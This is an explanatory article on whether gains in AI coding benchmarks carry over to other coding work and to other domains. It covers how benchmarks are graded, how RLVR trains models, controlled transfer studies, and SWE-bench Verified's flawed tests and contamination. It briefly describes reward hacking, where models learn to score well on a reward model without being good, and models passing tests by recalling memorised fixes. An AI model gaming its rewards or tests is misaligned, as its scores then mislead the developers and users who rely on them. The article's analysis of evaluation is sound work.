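# Whether gains in AI coding carry over to other tasks, and how to track multi-step ability over time

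## What does it mean to say that coding gains generalise?

Large language models are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and can then write text, including computer programs. Their developers report some of the fastest progress in programming. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that the leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a test that consists of changes to real software projects, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Asking whether coding gains generalise means asking how far such progress extends to other work, such as legal drafting, scientific research, fiction or everyday office tasks. People use "generalise" for several different claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

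### How a coding test works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. An evaluation suite is a collection of benchmarks or tasks that a developer or tester reports together as evidence of what a model can do. Many older benchmarks were lists of questions for the model to answer. The leading coding benchmarks now test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools and reacting to the results. An agent needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools and prompts and runs its steps. A typical coding harness lets the model open and edit files, run commands and read the error messages.

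An agent's score therefore measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. Computing resources also affect the score. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of technical command-line tasks, Anthropic measured a gap of 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least resources, which is often larger than the gap between competing models.

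OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard coding benchmark, is graded. Each of the 500 problems comes from an open-source project where someone reported a bug and a contributor submitted a fix with tests. The model gets the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Once the model has finished, the grading software runs two sets of tests on the changed code. Tests that failed before the human fix should now pass, and tests that passed both before and after it should still pass, which guards against a repair that breaks something else. The problem counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes.

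The usual summary figure is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves on a single try. Because it is an average, it can make an unreliable agent look more reliable than it is. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% chance of success on each try succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

Nobody has to read the code, so the procedure is fast and cheap, but the score is only as good as the tests. The tests for one SWE-bench Verified problem import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a model could fix the bug correctly under another name and fail. Tests that check too little let incomplete fixes pass. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. If that is right, a model that scores 80.3% has passed at least a third of the broken tasks, and it is hard to know what those passes mean.

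### How models learn to code, and why they get so much practice at it

A model is first trained to predict the next piece of text. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this initial training. Prompted with the beginning of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplies the right name, then rambles about the governor of Florida and executive orders. Post-training comes afterwards and shapes how a model solves tasks and answers people.

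Lambert sorts post-training into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference fine-tuning, people choose between pairs of answers, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The further one answer scores above another, the more likely people should be to prefer it. The language model is then trained to write answers that score well. The newest method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an openly published training recipe, introduced the name. RLVR also trains the model to write answers that score well, but it replaces the reward model with a verification function, a program that checks whether the answer is right. For code, the model writes several candidate programs for a problem, a computer runs each one against tests, and the training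 makes whatever led to the passing programs more likely.

The difference matters because a reward model is a guess about what people like. A language model trained long enough against one tends to find answers that score well without being good, a failure known as reward hacking. Tests can be gamed too, but less easily. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that roughly follows this logic. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding problems comes early because those rewards are the hardest to game, and training on preferences comes last because the risk is greatest there. Other developers combine the methods differently. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that made RLVR for reasoning famous, was trained by alternating between imitation and reinforcement learning, with its own best outputs serving as examples for the next round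 of imitation (*What Broke & Why*, 2026).

Coding suits RLVR unusually well because it supplies many verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked quickly and reliably. Open-ended tasks have no single correct result, and their quality is a matter of judgement. Anthropic notes, for example, that what counts as a comprehensive research report depends on what the report is for, and that experts may disagree about it. Open-ended writing has no automatic check at all, and according to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), models that train without one tend to produce fluent text of low quality. The line between the two kinds of task is blurry. Code that passes its tests may still be hard to read or maintain, and developers can make an essay more checkable with a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that another language model applies one by one. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026),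 training with a rubric depends heavily on the quality of the model that acts as judge.

Public projects also supply programming exercises, because they hold years of bug reports along with the fixes and tests. In the Amazon recipe, for example, code and coding-agent examples make up 15% of the samples in the supervised stage but 35% of the text the model learns from, because coding examples are long. Two of the seven later stages are also about coding.

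Demand has the same effect. Programmers pay for these tools, and AI companies use them heavily. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers at OpenAI run up coding-agent bills of as much as $23,000 a day. These bills are for the company's own computing and are not income from customers, but they show how much a model developer values better coding agents.

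### Four claims

When someone says that coding gains generalise, they may mean any of these:

- Training on code makes a model better at tasks other than code.
- Released models improve in all domains together, for whatever reason.
- New versions of a model do not get worse at anything.
- Higher scores mean that models do more useful work.

Only the claim about training on code is causal. It is a claim about transfer, which means that training on one kind of task improves performance on another. Testing for transfer requires an experiment in which researchers train one copy of a model on code and another copy for equally long on something else, then test both on tasks that neither has practised. Any difference in their results comes from what they trained on. The copy trained on code could also do worse, if that training crowds out other abilities.

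Models with high coding scores tend to have high scores elsewhere, but they may have been trained for those other tasks too, so comparing released models can't replace the experiment. For the Amazon recipe, Chang and colleagues started from the same base model as GLM-4.5-Air, which its developer had already post-trained and released, and they beat that release on every benchmark they report except creative writing. Their model scored 76.4 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, against 59.6 for GLM-4.5-Air. It scored 76.9 against 33.6 on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, and 93.0 against 32.7 on a simulated telecom help desk. These scores don't show how much the coding training contributed to the other two gains, because the recipe has separate stages for coding, following instructions and using tools in settings like the help desk. The instruction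 stage alone added 14 points on IFBench.

None of this rules out transfer in the Amazon model. Chang and colleagues tested each stage mainly on the skills it was meant to improve, so we can't tell from their figures how the coding stage affected other skills, such as creative writing. Comparing released models doesn't isolate the effect of coding training either, however large the sample. Newer models usually also differ from older ones in size, data, computing power and the number of domains that got their own training stage, and all of these can raise many scores at once. Coding and writing scores could even be correlated when coding training harms writing, if a later stage more than makes up for the harm.

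Testing the claim that released models improve in all domains together doesn't require knowing the cause. It requires results from many models on many kinds of task, under the same test conditions, over a few years. Those results may be all a customer needs to judge whether next year's model will be better at contracts. Transfer matters for work that nobody has found a way to train for directly. If gains in each domain come from that domain's own exercises and rewards, models won't improve at such work until someone builds usable rewards for it. If practice at code makes a model better at reasoning or planning in general, the improvement may come soon.

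A regression is a drop in performance on some task from one model version to the next. Finding regressions requires running both versions on the same tasks and comparing the results for each task separately, since the average can rise while some scores fall. Anthropic recommends that developers keep a set of tasks that the agent already solves nearly every time, so that any decline stands out. Small drops are hard to interpret. The Amazon model scored 67.8 on SWE-bench Verified after its coding-agent stage and 65.6 at the end of the whole recipe. Later training may have reduced its coding skill, since every stage changes the same parameters, but a difference of 2.2 points on 500 problems could easily be chance. No finite set of tests can establish that a model is "not worse at anything", though a single clear counterexample would refute it.

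Benchmark scores can also misrepresent how useful a model is. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 partly because of contamination, the presence of benchmark tasks or answers in a model's training data. All the leading models that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some of the tasks, and the company concluded that rising scores no longer reflected meaningful gains in real software development. Scores can understate usefulness too. Claude Opus 4.5 was marked as failing a flight-booking task in a customer-service benchmark because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer. Evidence from actual work is more relevant, but it can vary even within one company. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help,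 yet fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. Even a finished task is useful only to the extent that it saves more time than someone spends checking it.

### Being worse is not the same as improving slowly

Comparisons between coding and other work often confuse how well a model performs with how fast it is improving. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model can handle programming tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, but editing tasks that take only 15 minutes. By this measure, it is 64 times worse at editing. If both figures double every six months, then in a year the model will handle 64-hour programming tasks and one-hour editing tasks. It will still be 64 times worse at editing, even though it is improving at the same rate in both. Editing will reach today's programming level in three years, after six doublings.

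Such comparisons depend heavily on the units used. In the example, the gap grows from under 16 hours to 63 hours within the year, although the ratio between the two skills stays the same. Percentages distort the comparison in a different way, because a model that already solves 95% of a benchmark can gain only five more points, however fast its ability is growing. Real data show a pattern similar to the invented one. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports results as time horizons. A model's time horizon is roughly the length of task, measured in human working time, that it should complete half the time. METR found similar exponential trends in several domains, although the horizons themselves were quite different lengths.

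Researchers and commentators disagree about how far progress on verifiable tasks carries over to work where success is harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, calls this the central question. The writer Benjamin Todd thinks progress carries over well. In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026), he argues that sceptics mistake being worse at something for improving slowly, and that AI is only a couple of years behind on the tasks that are harder to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, instead see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and on open-ended tasks. Both descriptions would fit the invented model above, which is three years behind at editing and whose gap in hours quadruples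 every year. The two sides disagree about more than units only if AI improves at different rates on the two kinds of task.

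## Do higher coding scores carry over to other coding work?

Transfer should be easiest to find between similar tasks, so it makes sense to look first within programming. Two recent studies reach nearly opposite conclusions about whether practice at some coding tasks helps with others, partly because they measured different things.

### A training run that carried over

In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) took Kimi K2.7 Code, a coding model from Moonshot AI that anyone can download, and trained it further with reinforcement learning on 1,700 expert-built tasks. The model had to change a real software project in 1,000 of the tasks and produce a specific result at a command line in the other 700. The instructions set out individual requirements, such as edge cases, exact interfaces and, for the software projects, what had to stay unchanged.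 The model never saw the tests that graded the requested work.

Each attempt earned this reward:

reward = (requested checks passed ÷ all requested checks) × (1 if existing behaviour still works, otherwise 0)

An attempt that passes 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25, but one that passes all 12 and fails one of 100 tests of existing behaviour scores 0. The command-line tasks have no tests of existing behaviour, so their score is just the fraction of requested checks passed.

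Partial credit matters because training compares the model's eight attempts at each task, and the model learns nothing from them if all eight score the same. Under a pass-or-fail reward, that would happen 43% of the time on a task the model solves once in ten tries, and 66% of the time on one it solves once in twenty. With partial credit, training can still rank eight failed attempts. Giving a zero for breaking something stops the model from sacrificing old features to add new ones.

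Mehta and colleagues then compared the model before and after training on six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Solved before | Solved after | Gain (points) | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 439 of 731 (60.1%) | 474 of 731 (64.8%) | 4.7 | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | 35 of 113 (31.0%) | 49 of 113 (43.4%) | 12.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 60 of 89 (67.4%) | 73 of 89 (82.0%) | 14.6 | 1.8 to 26.8 |
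| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1 of 74 (1.4%) | 8 of 66 (12.1%) | 10.7 | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0 of 66 (0.0%) | 5 of 66 (7.6%) | 7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | 1 of 20 (5.0%) | 5 of 20 (25.0%) | 20.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 |

All six scores went up, but three of the intervals include zero, so the case for a real improvement depends on the combined results. The pooled gain over five sets of tasks is 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0, which chance alone would very rarely produce. Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, so the two count as one set.

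The size of the gain on any one benchmark is much less certain. On DeepSWE, where models add new features to existing projects, the untrained model scored 26.5% in the team's own run, but the public leaderboard gives 31.0% for the same model in the same harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the team used a published score for the untrained model instead of running it themselves. Anthropic found that changing only the computing resources could move scores on the benchmark's previous version by 6 points, so some of the 14.6-point gain may come from differences in setup.

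The experts wrote the training tasks before DeepSWE, SWE-Marathon and the two newest versions of Terminal-Bench came out, so they could not have modelled the tasks on these benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon also ran in harnesses that the model had not trained with. SWE-Marathon differs most from the training tasks. It requires building complete systems, some of which would take an expert an estimated 400 hours, longer than any training task. It is also the smallest benchmark, and its 20-point gain amounts to four more solved tasks.

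Mehta and colleagues think that the model learned habits of finishing work more than facts about programming. In the untrained model's 83 failed runs on DeepSWE, the median run still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. On a task in the web framework FastAPI with 20 requirements, the untrained model built nearly all of the feature but put two functions in the wrong place, contrary to requirement 18, and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model passed all 137. In another task, the code had to handle two ways of writing a function. The untrained model supported and tested only one, whereas the trained model started with the example in the instructions and then looked for cases that might break its code. Training also cut the median number of steps on DeepSWE from 150 to 98.

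The explanation is plausible, but the examples were selected from tasks that the untrained model failed and the trained model solved, where the trained model was bound to look more careful. The team did not count how often the habits appeared across all runs. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) reports such a count from a related experiment. After a model was trained on office tasks, the share of its SWE-Bench Pro runs that contained a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%.

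The experiment also had no second copy of the model trained for equally long on something else, so it can't separate the effect of these 1,700 tasks from the effect of more reinforcement learning of any kind. Mehta and colleagues ran the trained model once per benchmark and tested only coding. All three researchers work for Surge AI, which built the training tasks and has an interest in showing that such tasks are valuable.

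### Training that mostly did not

In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) examined seven published models that other groups had trained to fix reported bugs, the skill that SWE-bench Verified measures. Most had learned by imitating recorded runs of coding agents. The training raised scores on SWE-bench Verified by 13 to 33 points.

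To see whether anything else improved, the team, mostly employees of the software company JetBrains, built three tests from the code of Django, a web framework that supplies 46% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. In the generation test, the model writes a method (a small named unit of code) from a description. In the completion test, it finishes a half-written method, and in the repair test, it finds and fixes a broken one using an error report. Each test covers 359 methods, and an answer is right if it passes Django's own tests. The team also used LiveCodeBench, whose problems are self-contained puzzles. Using Django favoured the trained models, since any general skill at working in large projects ought to show up in the project that supplies so much of the benchmark.

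Seven trained models were each compared with their original model on four tests. The trained model did worse in 18 of the 28 comparisons and better in 10, and no model improved on all four tests. Six of the seven models improved at generation, by 0.3 to 4.7 points, but six got worse at completion, six at repair and five at LiveCodeBench. SWE-agent-LM-32B went from 7.0% to 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified, while its repair score fell from 47.4% to 40.1%. Each model had one attempt per task, so the small differences mean little, but the results don't look like a general gain in coding ability.

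Across all the models, formatting or parsing errors explain 47% of the cases in which a right answer turned into a failure, and in the other 53% the code itself was wrong. SWE-agent-LM-7B fell from 52.9% to 5.9% on generation largely because it wrapped its answers in tags meant for an agent harness, which the grading software could not read.

A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that the training taught the model to work through an agent harness. Shibaev and colleagues put SWE-agent-LM-32B and its original model in a harness and gave each ten steps to complete the generation tasks. The original solved 8.6% and the trained model 39.6%. Without the harness, when the models simply read the file and wrote the answer, the original scored 64.1% and the trained model 66.6%. With 75 steps in the harness, the trained model reached 63.5%, about the same as the original without one. The original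 could already write the code for these tasks but lacked practice at using a harness, so the training is valuable for agent work but does little for someone who wants a half-written method finished.

The team also trained six models, each on one of the three Django tasks. All six improved on the task they were trained on, by 5 to 23 points. On the other tasks, they got worse in 13 comparisons and better in 5. For example, a model trained on completion rose from 60.2% to 74.7% on completion but fell from 47.4% to 24.5% on repair.

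### Why the results differ

The two studies differ most in what they tested. All six of Mehta and colleagues' benchmarks involve an agent working in many steps, whereas most of the Django tests call for a single reply with no tools. Inside a harness, the models in the Django study also outperformed their original versions. Both studies are consistent with the idea that training a model as an agent improves its other work as an agent and does much less for coding in a single reply. That idea can't fully explain the results, because more than half of the Django regressions involved wrong code and not just a misplaced format.

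The training method probably matters as well. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate someone else's answers, including their format, while reinforcement learning strengthens some of the model's own attempts. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier research in which reinforcement learning carried over to new variants of a task while supervised fine-tuning led to memorisation. There is a hint of this in the Django study, where DeepSWE-Preview, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone, was the only model with more improvements than losses. Its scores changed by +0.3 on generation, +0.8 on completion, +4.5 on repair and −0.9 on LiveCodeBench. But it also started from a newer original model than the other six, so the training method may not explain the result.

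Size mattered in at least one case, SWE-agent-LM, which comes in two sizes trained on the same collection of tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 47 points on generation, while the 32-billion-parameter model gained 2.5. Kimi K2.7 Code has a trillion parameters, though it uses only 32 billion at a time, and it was already a strong coding agent before Mehta and colleagues began their work.

*Hybrid-Gym* (2026) describes experiments that changed one property of the training examples at a time and measured the effect on SWE-bench problems. Training on more complex tasks and longer runs carried over better. Training on short self-contained programs carried over poorly, even compared with training on writing documentation for a large project. These tests used only 50 easy problems, so the ranking may not hold for hard ones. Still, the results favour long tasks with many requirements, like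 those Surge AI built. Nobody has tested whether partial credit or the penalty for breaking things made a difference, since Mehta and colleagues used the same reward throughout.

How much a model gains can also depend on its starting skill. According to *daVinci-Env* (2026), training on software-engineering tasks raised Qwen2.5-32B from 61.4% to 90.5% on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and the larger Qwen2.5-72B from 66.8% to 76.3%. Here, training on large projects clearly improved performance on small self-contained problems, while in the Django study it mostly did not. Four of the seven Django models came from a version of Qwen2.5-32B that its developer had already specialised for code, and that version probably had less of this basic skill left to learn.

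No experiment has yet varied method, model size and data one at a time. The safest reading is that gains on one kind of coding task carry over to others under some conditions, and that a higher score on one benchmark isn't enough to show that they have. Shibaev and colleagues recommend that researchers who train a model on one kind of coding task also report its results on several others. Doing so would have exposed the losses in these seven cases.

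Large commercial models, whose developers train them on many kinds of tasks, improved more evenly, with some exceptions. In the Django tests, GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 on all three tasks. Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 27 points on completion but scored lower on repair (61.0% against 68.0%), a drop that a single coding score would not show.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

All of these comparisons depend on benchmarks measuring what they are meant to measure. SWE-bench Verified, which the training in the Django study targeted, is the best-documented case of a benchmark that stopped doing so. By early 2026, progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

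The company had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 tries. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the 138, was tests that accept only one particular implementation, as with the unmentioned function name described earlier. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things the problem description leaves out. In one case from SymPy, a mathematics library, a contributor had fixed three bugs in a single change. The benchmark's description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests check all three, so a model that does exactly what the description says will fail.

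By these figures, about 82 of the 500 problems are badly flawed. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, only 3 points above the best result at the time. OpenAI audited only problems that o3 found difficult, so more of the 500 could be flawed.

Models can pass a flawed test if the answer was in their training data. In one Django problem, the tests require a new parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 wrote that such a parameter had been added "around 4.1 or 4.2", a detail about later versions of Django that could only have come from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's reviewers had judged almost impossible, although memory may not explain all of them. Those 31 are worth 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months.

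To find out how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a problem's identifier, reproduced details of the description and the original fix, including the line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a programmer's comment from another fix.

The two faults make each other worse. When a test rejects correct solutions, a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage over one that works out a different correct solution. As models solve more of the sound problems, more of the remaining differences in score come from the flawed ones. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement because its questioning turned up far less contamination there. The company later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken, which suggests that moving to a newer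 benchmark solved only part of the problem.

### Would a maintainer merge the change?

Even a fair test checks only some of what programmers care about. Maintainers also want readable code, documentation and new tests that will catch future mistakes. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an early attempt to measure this gap. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its solutions and judged that none could be added to the project without changes, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate new tests, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a passing solution, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers spent on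 the tasks.

That study used a basic harness and a tiny sample from strict projects, and its reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers. METR's follow-up (2026) was better in most respects. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes from five models without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR scaled its results to allow for this variation in judgement. After scaling, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points lower than the automatic score, and they would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed the tests.

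In the follow-up, the acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score. METR considers this weak evidence of slower progress, and the difference is no longer significant when the sample includes only models that led the field at their release. The finding that the acceptance rate is lower than the automatic score is well supported. However, the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after a reviewer's comments, and METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now more than a year old.

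Asking maintainers to read every change is too slow for routine testing. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to capture maintainers' judgement in a benchmark instead. They work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task, turning their own standards into a list of criteria. Some criteria are blockers, which a change must meet for a maintainer to accept it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted total of the criteria met.

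The checks go beyond the usual tests. The agent's own tests must fail on the original code, since a test that passes before the repair can't be detecting the fault. Other checks limit how much the agent may change. A language model judges style and adapts the tests when a valid solution uses different names, which addresses the problem of narrow tests that spoiled SWE-bench Verified. In one task, the agent had to route all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function but printed the remaining lines directly. The program behaves correctly, but it will break if anyone later changes where warnings are sent, and the maintainer had made this flaw a reason to reject the change.

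Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the version released in October, which has larger tasks, shorter on guidance than those of most coding benchmarks, and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness. If the instructions point out a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar piece of code nearby, the agent should fix both. Every model that Cognition compared scored lower than on the previous version, but some fell much further than others:

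| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

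A score of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of the changes clear every blocker, since those that do can still lose marks for style. It is not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. The scores also don't measure how often these models succeed at ordinary programming, because Cognition set out to build hard tasks. They do show that two models about 10 points apart on one coding benchmark, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3, can be about 28 points apart on a stricter one.

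Cognition's SWE-2 offers a second look at transfer. According to *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Cognition made the model by giving Kimi K3, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning for coding, another round of it. That added 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1 and between 4.5 and 5.8 on three other coding benchmarks. SWE-2 is also 6.2 points ahead of Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 2.0, which came out seven weeks after SWE-2, so the gain from training carried over to harder tasks and stricter grading. Cognition also wrote the benchmark, which may have helped. SWE-2 did lose its lead over Grok 4.7, going from 2.4 points ahead on the older version to 4.7 points behind on the new one.

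## Does training on code improve performance outside code?

Practice at one kind of coding task doesn't always help with another, so there is little reason to expect training on code to help equally with arithmetic, law and conversation. Several research groups have tested its effect by changing what a model trains on and measuring performance on other tasks. Earlier experiments added code to the initial training text, and later ones used reinforcement learning. The results range from clear losses to large gains, and a good part of the variation comes from how well the starting model could already answer questions.

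### Code in the initial training text

*To Code or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained only on text with models also trained on code. The models had between 470 million and 2.8 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and world knowledge by up to 4.2%. Written answers also won up to 6.6% more often when another model judged them. These are relative gains, so a reasoning score of 50 would rise to 54.1 at most.

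In such comparisons, if every model is trained on the same total amount of text, a model trained on more code sees less prose, and any loss may come from the missing prose. Adding code on top of the prose avoids this, but any gain may then come from the extra training. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2024) used both designs with models of 374 million parameters. In one series, every model was trained on 132 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with the share of code ranging from zero to 90%. In the other, every model was trained on 132 billion tokens of English plus up to 132 billion tokens of code. The team also trained comparison models on equally large amounts of English alone.

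Training on more code improved performance on arithmetic with large numbers and on translating English sentences into logical formulas when familiar words or structures appeared in new positions. In the harder cases of one such translation test, accuracy rose by about 1.5 points for every extra 10 percentage points of code in the training data. Better bracket matching alone doesn't explain this gain, since the share of formulas with matching brackets rose far less or not at all. When the total amount of training data stayed the same, arithmetic scores peaked at 40% to 50% code.

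Models trained on more code did worse at some tasks that depend on language or facts, including turning active sentences into passive ones, judging whether an indirect reply meant yes or no, and answering general-knowledge questions such as how many legs a horse has. These losses also appeared when the amount of English stayed the same, so a reduction in English text can't fully explain them. Among the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large and varied collection, those that code helped most improved by more than chance would explain, but the average change across all the multiple-choice tasks was not statistically significant.

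The two studies conflict less on world knowledge than they seem to. Petty and colleagues point out that Aryabumi and colleagues also found that world knowledge declined as the share of code rose, and that performance on natural-language tasks fell once code exceeded 25%. A modest share of code may help broadly, while a large share weakens the model's command of language and facts. Neither study covers reinforcement learning, and Kimi K2.7 Code, the model in the Surge AI coding experiment, is about 350 times larger than the largest model in either study.

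### Reinforcement learning on code or maths

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran an observational study and a controlled one. For the observational study, they took 18 openly available models that other groups had post-trained with reinforcement learning and compared each with the model it started from. They used 16 benchmarks in maths, coding and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which covers medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables. Models post-trained on maths, code or both gained an average of 11.08 points on the maths benchmarks and 5.82 on coding, but lost 0.27 on the knowledge benchmarks.

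Some individual scores changed a lot despite that near-zero average. DeepCoder-14B-Preview, which was trained on code alone, fell from 72.0% to 50.0% on FinBench, a set of finance problems, but changed by at most one point on the other four knowledge benchmarks. Some of the gains seem to come from restoring a model's use of skills it already had rather than teaching it new ones. One 7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.5% to 76.8% on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, but its starting model was already a coding specialist and could almost certainly write short programs. Like any comparison of released models, the study can't show what caused these changes.

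In the controlled study, Hu and colleagues trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40,000 problems each. One copy trained on maths, one on code and one on knowledge problems, all with the same algorithm and settings. Each right answer earned a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0. Training on maths helped with code, raising scores on six of the seven coding benchmarks. Training on code helped less with maths, where scores rose on two of the four benchmarks and fell on the other two. The code copy's overall performance on the knowledge benchmarks fell by a statistically significant margin.

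| Knowledge benchmark | Before training | After code | After maths | After knowledge problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6% | 66.2% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1% | 22.2% | 23.3% | 22.1% |
| TabFact (claims about tables) | 66.8% | 66.4% | 67.8% | 65.8% |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6% | 59.1% | 58.5% | 58.4% |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0% | 47.2% | 44.7% | 41.4% |
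| Plain average | 53.0% | 52.2% | 51.6% | 50.3% |

The copy that practised knowledge problems did worst on the knowledge benchmarks, where even this direct practice failed to raise scores. (Hu and colleagues weight each benchmark by its number of questions, so their averages differ from the unweighted ones here, but they also found a significant loss for that copy.) We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether code practice would carry over to knowledge work in a setting where direct practice helps.

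The loss after code practice may not be robust either. DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview, one of the 18 models in the observational study, started from the same model and trained on code alone. It improved on four of these five benchmarks, gaining 6 points on FinBench. The starting model matters too. When the team used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct instead, practice on maths problems raised its average score outside maths by 1.4 points.

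Hu and colleagues think practice carries over between two kinds of task when they need similar reasoning. To check, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve 1,470 tasks and had another model label each reasoning step, for example as planning, setting up or checking. They then measured how much the mix of steps differed between subjects, with 0 meaning an identical mix. The difference was 0.18 between maths and code, 0.29 between maths and the knowledge tasks, and 0.69 between code and the knowledge tasks. The order fits their results, although three pairs of subjects are too few to test the idea properly.

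### When a gain or loss is really about format

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Can One Domain Help Others?* that the same training on code can help one model and harm a closely related one. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on 12,000 coding problems with reinforcement learning, then tested both on maths and logic. The base version had only been through initial training, while the instruct version had also been post-trained to follow instructions.

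| Test | Base, before | Base, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 56.4% | 50.8% | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 10.0% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |
| Countdown (combine numbers to reach a target) | 1.1% | 0.0% | 24.4% | 22.6% |
| Knights and Knaves (work out who is lying) | 17.9% | 13.9% | 10.1% | 17.6% |
| Zebra (logic grids) | 0.3% | 31.2% | 31.5% | 32.1% |

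The base version got worse on four of the five tests and the instruct version got better on four. AIME has only 30 questions, and each version's score on it changed by just one question, in opposite directions. After looking at the base version's answers, Li and colleagues suggested that practising coding problems, which require a rigid kind of answer, had made the model present its answers to other problems inconsistently, so the grading software often couldn't find them. SWE-agent-LM-7B failed many of the Django tests for a similar reason.

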